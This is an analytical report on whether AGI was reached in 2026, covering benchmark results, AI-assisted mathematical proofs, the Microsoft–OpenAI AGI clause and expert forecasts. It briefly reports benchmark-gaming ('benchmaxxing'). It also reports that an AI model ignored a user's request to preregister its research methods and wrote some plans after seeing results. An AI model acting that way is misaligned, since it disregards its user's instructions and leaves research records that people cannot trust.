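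The Next Web also stresses that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The software around the model clearly made a great difference. The Next Web reports that Nvidia had built a harness in which a competitor, Claude Opus 5, cleared every level. Depending on how much Nvidia's harness helped, a nearly perfect score may not distinguish Astra from a model that nobody had announced as the beginning of the AGI era.

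The standard harness is fairer for ranking models because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. The higher score is more informative for comparing Astra with people, though, because the human participants could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. Preserving the model's reasoning gives it the same ability without adding any information about the game.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. This is reasonable, because an intelligent person with a poor memory can get by if they know what to write down. But ARC Prize has not tested people under that limitation, so the human results don't show how hard the games are with it. In a further experiment, Astra could write and run its own programs while it played. This time Astra had the advantage, as ARC Prize acknowledges, because the human participants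 had no such tools, or even a notepad.

ARC Prize would not have declared AGI on the basis of either score. When it launched the test, it said that a top score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. Co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Some of OpenAI's own figures were less stable than ARC Prize's. According to The Next Web, a Fortune journalist compared archived copies of the launch page and found that five results had changed after publication. Astra's reported rate of invented facts went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy used the word "benchmaxxing" for repeating tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered the more innocent explanation that results often shift in the last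 hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should have to say what changed.

### Astra and the other proposed tests

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. One, the Lovelace test, requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design. Others require it to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, earn a university degree or do ordinary jobs. The comparison has gaps. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the society cites evidence from earlier GPT models, and a model without a robot can't attempt to make coffee.

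Astra's results on newer benchmarks were uneven. The society lists OpenAI's reported scores of 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use) and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests are not directly comparable, but these scores do not suggest that all of Astra's abilities had reached the highest level.

Independent testing also raised doubts about Brockman's description of Astra as a "generational leap". The Next Web reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its general index at the time, the same as the model Astra replaced and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did much better than its predecessor on some tests but worse on one weighted towards economically valuable tasks. The size of the improvement therefore depends a good deal on which tasks are tested.

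OpenAI's own definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that one of the company's benchmarks for such work was also missing from the launch. The newsletter Tech Trenches identified it as GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. The newsletter acknowledged that a high score on GDPval would not have proved that Astra was AGI, because the benchmark tests single tasks instead of jobs that last for months. Such a score would still have been more relevant to OpenAI's definition than a score on puzzle games.

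Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence that an AI's intelligence was general. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of an unfamiliar video game. Others require professional skill, such as writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, or converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The last three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel.

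Forrester objects that several of these tasks describe superintelligence. It adds that Marcus had helped to develop the definition by Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues, which asks only for the abilities of a well-educated adult. The objection is largely right. Three of the ten tasks call for prize-winning work, and a system must succeed at eight, so it must do at least one of those three. No person could do eight of the tasks at the required level. Success would therefore be very good evidence of AGI, but a system could fail and still be AGI. However, Marcus and Brundage had published their list at the end of 2024, so Marcus did not raise the standard in response to Astra.

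Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system reasons about new problems and adapts to them, which is only part of human intelligence. Because AGI is supposed to be general, he doubts that there will ever be a single test for it. If he is right, AGI won't be recognised suddenly through one benchmark, though a large set of results could still be convincing.

Rebecca Johnson went further, saying that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem" because no definition is stable enough to test against. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI on the public evidence. But if the concept is too unstable to test against, nobody can show that Astra lacks general intelligence either, so her argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the question can't be settled. She is more convincing when she says that a high score on a particular test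 cannot by itself establish that a system belongs to a fundamentally different category.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a mathematical result that seemed to support its larger claim. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to anyone who could show whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always remain smooth. OpenAI said it had proved that they sometimes do not, because the equations allow a fluid's speed to become infinite, which Scientific American notes is impossible in nature.

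According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company produced the proof with an internal model that it described as significantly more capable than Astra, running about 10,000 copies for some 88 hours. Astra only checked the result. The AGI Society sensibly points out that what several systems have achieved between them is not evidence that any one of them can do it all. The proof made it more plausible that OpenAI was building something close to AGI, but it was much weaker evidence about the product Brockman had announced.

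The proof's status is also less certain than an ordinary theorem's. OpenAI said it had certified the proof with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. But the proof applies to a fluid under an external force, and The Next Web considers it an open question whether such a result solves the Clay Institute's problem. The official description of the problem accepts some examples with a smooth external force, so specialists must determine whether OpenAI's meets the conditions. In November, Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported that mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reported that by early December they were still less confident in it than in a newer proof by a competitor's model.

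There was also a dispute about credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI started working on the problem after learning about a method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this.

### "Jagged AGI"

In November, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, asked whether a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was AGI. He had tried it before its public launch. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he first defined AGI, which neither Brockman nor Huang had done, as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He acknowledged that this leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most real jobs. He concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, or what he calls "Jagged AGI".

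Mollick gave the model difficult tasks in several fields. From a single prompt, it worked out how to control a tiny keyboard with light-up keys, for which he could find no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. He also asked it to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects, then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. He thought the plan would have been impressive work from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before the business opened, so the experiment did not test whether the model could run a company.

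The model's weaknesses were mostly in judgement. When Mollick asked for original academic research, the model found that company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17 per cent after the state cut its fee from $50 to $1. He thought the work was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked it to register its methods in advance, but it kept its plans within the project instead and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

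In another task, the model recreated a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden had taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but dull, and its next was a childish game. It could correct each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it identified none of them itself. Designers of cognitive tests worry about a similar gap in metacognition, because a system that can't tell good work from bad needs supervision.

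Mollick's assessment is one person's judgement of tasks he chose himself, and no human experts did the same work for comparison. It is still more useful than a bare announcement, because readers can see his definition and much of what the model produced. It also shows that recognising AGI may not be sudden, even for someone looking for the boundary. He settled on "almost" because he found the system clearly better than experts in some respects and worse in others.

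### The Riemann hypothesis and the claim of superintelligence

On 20 November, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, announced that he and an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a mathematical function closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude had tried to prove it and failed, though the attempt led to a smaller result.

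The proof came closer than Astra's launch to the kind of surprise Vinge had expected. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the problem, told AFP that he "did not see this coming at all" and doubted that any human had been about to find it.

Claude and Alpöge worked on the argument together. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced the technique with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how many the argument needed. He also credits Claude with other crucial steps, and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the argument Claude had supplied.

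He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, because a full written version would have run to more than 250,000 pages. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but not that the statement is the famous hypothesis. So reviewers had to check the wording and make sure nobody had slipped in an extra assumption.

They did so quickly. In Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said he had verified the code on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks. On 21 November, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent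 tools matched the theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and that separate programs then checked the proof. The organisations' certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version.

So there is very good evidence that the original hypothesis is true, but not yet a proof that people can follow. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medallist, said that nobody fully understood it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the code to 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to study. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that in early December the Clay Institute had still not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. The institute's rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, and its president,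 Martin Bridson, said that they date from "a pre-AI era".

Mathematicians could accept the result within a day because Mathlib already contained a precise statement of the hypothesis, and they trusted the software that checked the proof against it. AGI has no comparable statement, so people who agreed about the theorem drew different conclusions about the machine. In Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, Bridson warns against underestimating AI's raw intellectual ability compared with people's. Nestor Guillen of New York University thought Alpöge's account made the system look "more like a tool". The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a feat of engineering rather than mountaineering.

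Cheng's comparison works if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding. It is less persuasive as an argument about ability, because a valid proof can't skip any step of the problem the way a helicopter skips the climb. The result is strong evidence of exceptional mathematical ability in a system working with an expert, but it gives little evidence about whether that system could run a business or edit its own writing. Mollick's tests of Fable 5.2 can't show this either, because Anthropic had not released the version of Claude that Alpöge used.

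Elon Musk made the biggest claim. On 22 November, according to El Cronista, he replied to a post about the Riemann hypothesis by declaring that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcoming readers to the singularity. He did not say which model he meant. He had made a similar claim months earlier, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 30.2 per cent. At the time, Marcus called the idea that AI had passed the singularity "laughable", because the term usually implies a system that can do everything an expert can and much more.

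Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, replied to Musk that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that robots can't match what an untrained eight-year-old can do. His examples would not count against AGI under the many definitions that leave out physical skill. They are stronger evidence against a claim of superintelligence, if that means surpassing people at practically everything. The comparison of learning times is inexact, because a 17-year-old starts lessons with years of experience of moving around and watching traffic.

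## The Microsoft–OpenAI contract and who would have declared AGI

Brockman, Huang and Musk could make their announcements in 2026 without legal consequence. Until that spring, a formal declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI could have ended some of Microsoft's rights to its technology, so the two companies had to agree on who would make that decision and how. They changed the rules twice and then dropped them, while Musk tried to get a court to settle the matter.

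| Version | Who would decide | Criterion | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Better than people at most economically valuable work | Rights to AGI itself |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI | The same, plus the ability to earn about $100 billion | Access to later models, though reports differ |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Unpublished | Exclusivity, a share of revenue, access to research methods |
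| April 2026 | Nobody | None | No payments |

### A board of six

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

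In 2023, OpenAI said the six directors of its nonprofit parent would decide when it had achieved AGI. According to VentureBeat, the company said such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier systems, but OpenAI would control the most valuable one.

This arrangement had a charitable purpose. When OpenAI created a company in 2019 that could take investors' money, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and promised anything above that to the nonprofit. Investors would profit from technology developed before AGI, and the nonprofit would decide what to do with AGI.

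The phrase "most economically valuable work" was a weak test because it left so much to the directors' judgment. They could declare AGI prematurely to escape a contract they regretted. They also had a reason to wait too long, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers. Cutting Microsoft off would have put that funding at risk. According to documents from Musk's lawsuit read by GeekWire, former OpenAI executive Mira Murati testified that Altman had told her meeting a $100 million revenue target for 2022 was important for keeping Microsoft's investment.

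Microsoft also influenced the choice of directors. In November 2023, the board fired Altman, and much of the staff threatened to leave. While Altman negotiated his return, he sent Microsoft executives names of possible new directors. GeekWire quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answering "No" to one name, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, answering "Strong strong no" to another. Microsoft had no board seat, but GeekWire describes its role as something like a "shadow veto".

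Musk's lawyers chose which of these documents to file, so the record is incomplete. Nothing in the messages suggests that the executives were thinking about AGI. There was still a conflict of interest, because Microsoft had helped choose the people who could declare AGI and would lose the most if they did.

### The $100 billion threshold

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 on a financial condition for AGI. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

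Accounts of the report differ on whether the profit test replaced the older definition of AGI. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* treats profit as the whole test and calls it "patently ludicrous". The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says a system would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. According to Fortune (2025), only OpenAI could declare that it had reached AGI until the companies changed the rules in October 2025.

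A profit threshold is a sensible way to protect an investor, though it is a strange definition of intelligence. It prevented OpenAI from withholding its technology from Microsoft until it had built something capable of paying its investors in full. That was perhaps many years away, since The Decoder reports that OpenAI did not expect to make an annual profit until 2029.

Suppose OpenAI builds a system that only chooses which advertisement to show each person, and it makes a profit of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion in five years. This system would wrongly qualify as AGI if profit were the contract's only condition, but not if the contract also required it to outperform people at most valuable work.

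Suppose OpenAI builds a system that does the work of accountants, lawyers and engineers better than they do, without supervision, and gives it away for free. Under a test of actual profits, the system would never count as AGI, even though it outperforms people, because it has to meet both conditions. OpenAI could point to the phrase "ability to generate" and argue that the system would have earned $100 billion if the company had charged for it. But that depends on the price and on whether a competitor offers something equally good for less, so the same system could count as AGI if OpenAI had a monopoly but not if it had rivals.

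The AGI threshold may not have been a fixed amount either. California Insider, reporting on the 2026 trial, gives Microsoft's target return as $92 billion, rising by 20 per cent a year from 2025. If the threshold followed that target, it would have more than doubled by 2030, regardless of progress in the technology.

How much Microsoft stood to lose is also uncertain. The Decoder cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that declaring AGI would end the partnership and cut Microsoft off from future products. GeekWire's account of the terms is closer to Futurism's.

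Futurism also reported that Nadella doubted anyone could achieve AGI, while Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare it. Each man's opinion suited his company's interests, which makes their opinions poor evidence about the technology. It does not show that either was insincere, since a company that expected AGI soon would have been less likely to sign such a contract.

### The expert panel

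OpenAI lost its sole right to declare AGI because it needed Microsoft's permission to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. According to GeekWire, the 2019 agreement required investors who had contributed most of the money to approve such changes, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* says OpenAI stood to lose up to $10 billion in funding if it did not complete the conversion by the end of 2025.

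On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. If the panel agreed, OpenAI would no longer have to share revenue with Microsoft, though it would make the payments it owed over a longer period. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep until 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, including the right to host the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, would last only until AGI.

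In return for its approval, Microsoft secured terms that made an AGI declaration much less dangerous to it. It could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It could also develop AGI itself or with other partners. OpenAI still had a strong financial reason to declare AGI. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20 per cent. That revenue was more than $20 billion in 2025, so if the share applied to all of it, a successful declaration would have saved OpenAI at least $4 billion a year.

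The panel could stop OpenAI from making a false declaration for the sake of that money, but it had nothing to verify if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all but one of the nonprofit's current directors also serve on the company's board. The people responsible for the charitable mission were therefore also responsible for a business that would save billions if they declared AGI.

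The announcement left out who would choose the experts, how many had to agree and what they should look for. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed, but published neither.

The choice of experts could easily have decided the result. The four academics who wrote the Comment in Nature and their critics Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus could all plausibly have claimed the expertise to sit on the panel. Any three of the academics would have verified a declaration that the three critics would have rejected on the same evidence. A published criterion would have reduced this problem, though the experts could still have disagreed about whether a system met it.

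### Dates and a cap

The companies replaced the arrangement two months after saying that nothing had changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider.

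The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison, The Verge and the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) all read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause. They are almost certainly right about the payments. They may not be right about research methods, because the companies did not say whether a declaration of AGI could still end Microsoft's access to those methods.

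The new payment terms do not require anyone to recognise AGI, because they depend on whether 2030 has arrived or the payments have reached their limit. Both are easy to verify, and neither company can change the result by announcing a breakthrough.

Under a rule based on dates, Microsoft can still get a commercial licence to AGI, which the 2019 contract was supposed to prevent. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, the licence will cover it for several years. The companies had already given up most of that protection in October 2025, when they extended the licence to models built after AGI.

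### Musk's request to the court

Musk had tried to have the original clause enforced. He helped found OpenAI and gave it $44.6 million, but later started a competitor, xAI. In early 2024, he sued OpenAI and asked the court to find that GPT-4 was AGI. The Decoder quotes his central claim, that GPT-4 was "an AGI algorithm" and therefore outside the exclusive licence Microsoft had obtained in September 2020.

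The complaint made this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client believes but does not know first-hand. According to an article that Siegler quotes, the complaint cited the "Sparks" study by Microsoft's own researchers. Musk was using the researchers' enthusiasm for GPT-4 to argue that Microsoft had no right to the model.

He also argued that the board could not be trusted to decide. The complaint, reproduced on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, alleges that Altman handpicked the new directors with Microsoft's blessing and calls them "ill equipped by design" to determine independently whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Later evidence that Microsoft had vetted board candidates gives this allegation some support.

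His case that GPT-4 was AGI was much weaker. The "Sparks" study did not claim that GPT-4 was a complete AGI, and The Decoder notes that the model did badly on GAIA, a reasoning benchmark. Hendrycks and his colleagues later scored it at 27 per cent of the way to AGI. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent".

Musk had a conflict of interest too. He argued that if GPT-4 was AGI, OpenAI had to make its technology more freely available, which could have benefited his own AI company, xAI.

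Musk withdrew the first lawsuit in June 2024, before a court had ruled on the request about GPT-4, and filed a second in federal court that August. Fortune (2024) reports that the second suit sought three times the money he had donated and the release of the research behind GPT-4. According to LawInc's *Musk vs. Altman*, it still raised the possibility that OpenAI's latest systems were AGI.

In its answer to the second lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". This description omits autonomy and economic value, so taken literally it would include a chess program. OpenAI was introducing its mission, not proposing a test, but the difference from the definition in its contract with Microsoft could have mattered if a court had needed to decide what AGI was.

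By the time the second case reached trial in 2026, it was about whether OpenAI's leaders had broken the terms of a charitable trust and enriched themselves unfairly. The Information wrote that AGI was "ever-present" at the trial but "eluded direct discussion". The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

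On 18 May, after less than two hours of discussion, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They therefore did not need to consider whether Microsoft had helped in the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal and, in a post quoted in Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, complained that the court had ruled only on a "calendar technicality". The court had indeed not ruled on the merits, but the case was about an alleged broken promise to a charity, and a jury could have found for Musk without deciding whether GPT-4 was AGI.

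### Why the companies dropped the clause

The companies may have made the April agreement because they had found it impossible to settle whether AGI had been reached. They had tried a board, a profit threshold and a panel, and each could have given the wrong answer. Ars Technica called AGI a "hard-to-gauge benchmark", and OpenAI said that the new agreement offered "certainty" and "greater predictability". Payments now end on a fixed date, which is easier to predict than when unnamed experts will agree on what AGI means.

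However, there is no public sign that anyone tried and failed to use the panel. OpenAI never formally declared AGI, so the panel had nothing to verify. The companies dropped the procedure six months after creating it and two months after confirming it. They did not say they had concluded that nobody could judge AGI.

The commercial explanation fits the timing better. On the day of the February statement, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Microsoft hinted it might challenge the deal but took no legal action. The October agreement restricted what OpenAI could sell through Amazon, and the April agreement removed the restriction. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, emphasised that the company's products would now be available "across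 all clouds", according to W.Media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms*.

Without the clause, OpenAI could no longer end its payments early by declaring AGI, but the deal limited the total it would pay and left it free to sell anywhere. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity. In return, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue and could count on OpenAI's payments until 2030 or until they reached the limit. Microsoft's exclusive rights had been due to last only until AGI, so giving them up in April also meant that a declaration would change much less.

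OpenAI's planned share offering may have been another reason for dropping the AGI clause. Investors would want to know how long a fifth of the company's revenue would go to Microsoft, and the panel made that hard to predict. Fortune reports that the May verdict cleared the way for the offering. Neither company has publicly said that the offering was a reason for dropping the clause.

The evidence therefore suggests that the companies dropped the clause mainly as part of a commercial bargain. The vagueness of AGI probably made the clause easier to trade away, since neither company could be sure what it was worth. Scientists can accept a judgement that is only probable and may change, but a company planning its budget needs to know when its payments will stop. Dropping the clause shows that AGI was an inconvenient trigger for a contract, but it doesn't show that nobody could ever recognise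 AGI.

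## Expert panels and forecasts that define AGI by agreement

OpenAI and Microsoft never said how many members of their expert panel would have had to agree before a declaration of AGI took effect. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked forecasters when more than half of a group of experts would say that AGI exists. This majority threshold puts the gradual-consensus view in a form that someone could check.

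### A majority of the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May.

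Panellists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than 50 per cent of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this, assuming it happened at all. For this purpose, AGI meant a commercially available system that met two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with how well people performed in 2025.
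- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this definition strict. A system that did better than nine in ten lawyers, doctors and engineers, but only eight in ten translators, would fail. Oddly, the second condition means that a system that cost six times as much as human labour could become AGI through a price cut. Fixing the comparison at 2025 is sensible because professionals who use AI will probably get better at their jobs, which would otherwise raise the standard.

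The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of majority agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

The institute's heading describes this as a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", which is too strong. The 50 per cent chance by 2050 assumes that agreement comes eventually, and the median expert gives that only an 80 per cent chance. Someone who gave the median answer to both questions would therefore put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40 per cent. By the same reasoning, the chance would be 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, and would reach 50 per cent in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people. A footnote also describes AGI differently,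 as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

In an earlier survey from autumn 2023, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, asked experts and analysts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of the 231 who answered, 45 per cent thought it likely, 49 per cent thought it unlikely and 6 per cent didn't know. The centre described AGI only as AI that can apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks and domains. It did not specify what would count as achieving AGI or how many scientists would have to agree.

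The 45 per cent is the share of respondents who thought an outcome likely, whereas the 20 per cent that the LEAP medians imply for 2039 is a probability. LEAP's definition is also much stricter. The gap between the two figures is therefore not evidence that experts have become more doubtful.

### Forecasting a verdict

Predicting what a panel will say is different from predicting what machines will be able to do. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, made this point about an earlier question. The institute had asked what share of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average expert answered 23 per cent, and the institute's report presented this as a 23 per cent chance that progress would be rapid.

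In titotal's example, an expert believes there is a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel has a 90 per cent chance of recognising it if it happens, and a 20 per cent chance of wrongly announcing it if it doesn't. The probability that the panel's verdict will be "rapid" is therefore (0.23 × 0.9) + (0.77 × 0.2), or about 36 per cent. Without making any error, she forecasts a "rapid" verdict with a probability 13 percentage points higher than the one she gives to rapid progress itself.

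The institute corrected its wording but defended the approach. It argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which description of progress came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasters. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that a stubborn expert who would call any outcome "rapid" can still usefully forecast what his colleagues will say. titotal agreed that some questions should be scoreable, but replied that nobody can separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel using a single number.

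The AGI question asks for the probability of a majority, so it avoids the confusion between a share and a probability, but not the other problem titotal raises. One forecaster might answer 80 per cent because she thinks AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and trusts the panel completely. Another might give the same answer because he thinks the chance is only 70 per cent, is sure the panel would recognise a real AGI, and suspects it has a one-in-three chance of accepting a system that falls short. titotal proposes asking people separately what they expect to happen and how they expect the panel to vote.

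It is also unclear who would be voting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey, but the AGI question runs to 2100. Panellists in 2050 would be mostly different people, perhaps with different ideas of what AGI has to do.

### Lists of tasks

On the forecasting website Metaculus, two long-running questions define AGI by listing tasks that a single system must be able to do. In January 2020, a user called Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, asked when someone would announce a system that met the easier list. The same tasks appear in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, an early version of the question, which says that a typical college-educated person could easily do all four:

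- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- Score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT papers.
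- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026, according to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick said that AI models had already met the other criteria and only the Atari game remained. He is probably right about the abilities, but the exact terms are harder to meet. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 that put a student at the 75th percentile in 2016, but outsiders cannot check how many SAT papers were in its training data. GPT-4 also scored 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style questions. That is just below the required 90, though newer models may well do better.

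The Turing test criterion is the most disputed. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019 and never awarded its silver medal, and a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous". Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the criterion as a test in which reasonably well-informed judges try to expose the machine. The small talk in most of Jones and Bergen's games would hardly qualify. Some forecasters have also pointed out that a judge could expose a commercial model by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse, so the model could fail for reasons that have little to do with its intelligence.

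In 2018, an OpenAI program built for such games sometimes found all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and could not do the other tasks. GPT-6 Astra's performance on unfamiliar puzzle games makes it more plausible that a general model could now succeed. If nobody has tried under the stated conditions, the criterion remains unmet, though a model may already be able to meet it.

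Metaculus's harder question uses a different list of four criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces for a prediction market. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to identify it as a machine and can send images and audio as well as text. It must also assemble a detailed model car from instructions when connected to suitable robot hardware. The last two criteria use question sets that Dan Hendrycks helped to create before he worked on his definition of AGI. One requires an average of 90 per cent on questions from dozens of subjects, with at least 75 per cent in each, and the other requires the system to solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

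The knowledge criterion looks easy for current models, but researchers who checked the answer key in 2024 found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they examined. A system that knew virology perfectly could therefore score below 75 per cent by answering correctly. There seems to be no public demonstration of a single system meeting the conversation and robotics criteria.

Both Metaculus questions were still open in late October 2026. The median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the easier list, from about 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November 2030 for the harder one, from about 1,900. A year earlier, the medians had been October 2027 and June 2033, so the date for the harder list had moved earlier by more than two and a half years, while the date for the easier list had hardly changed.

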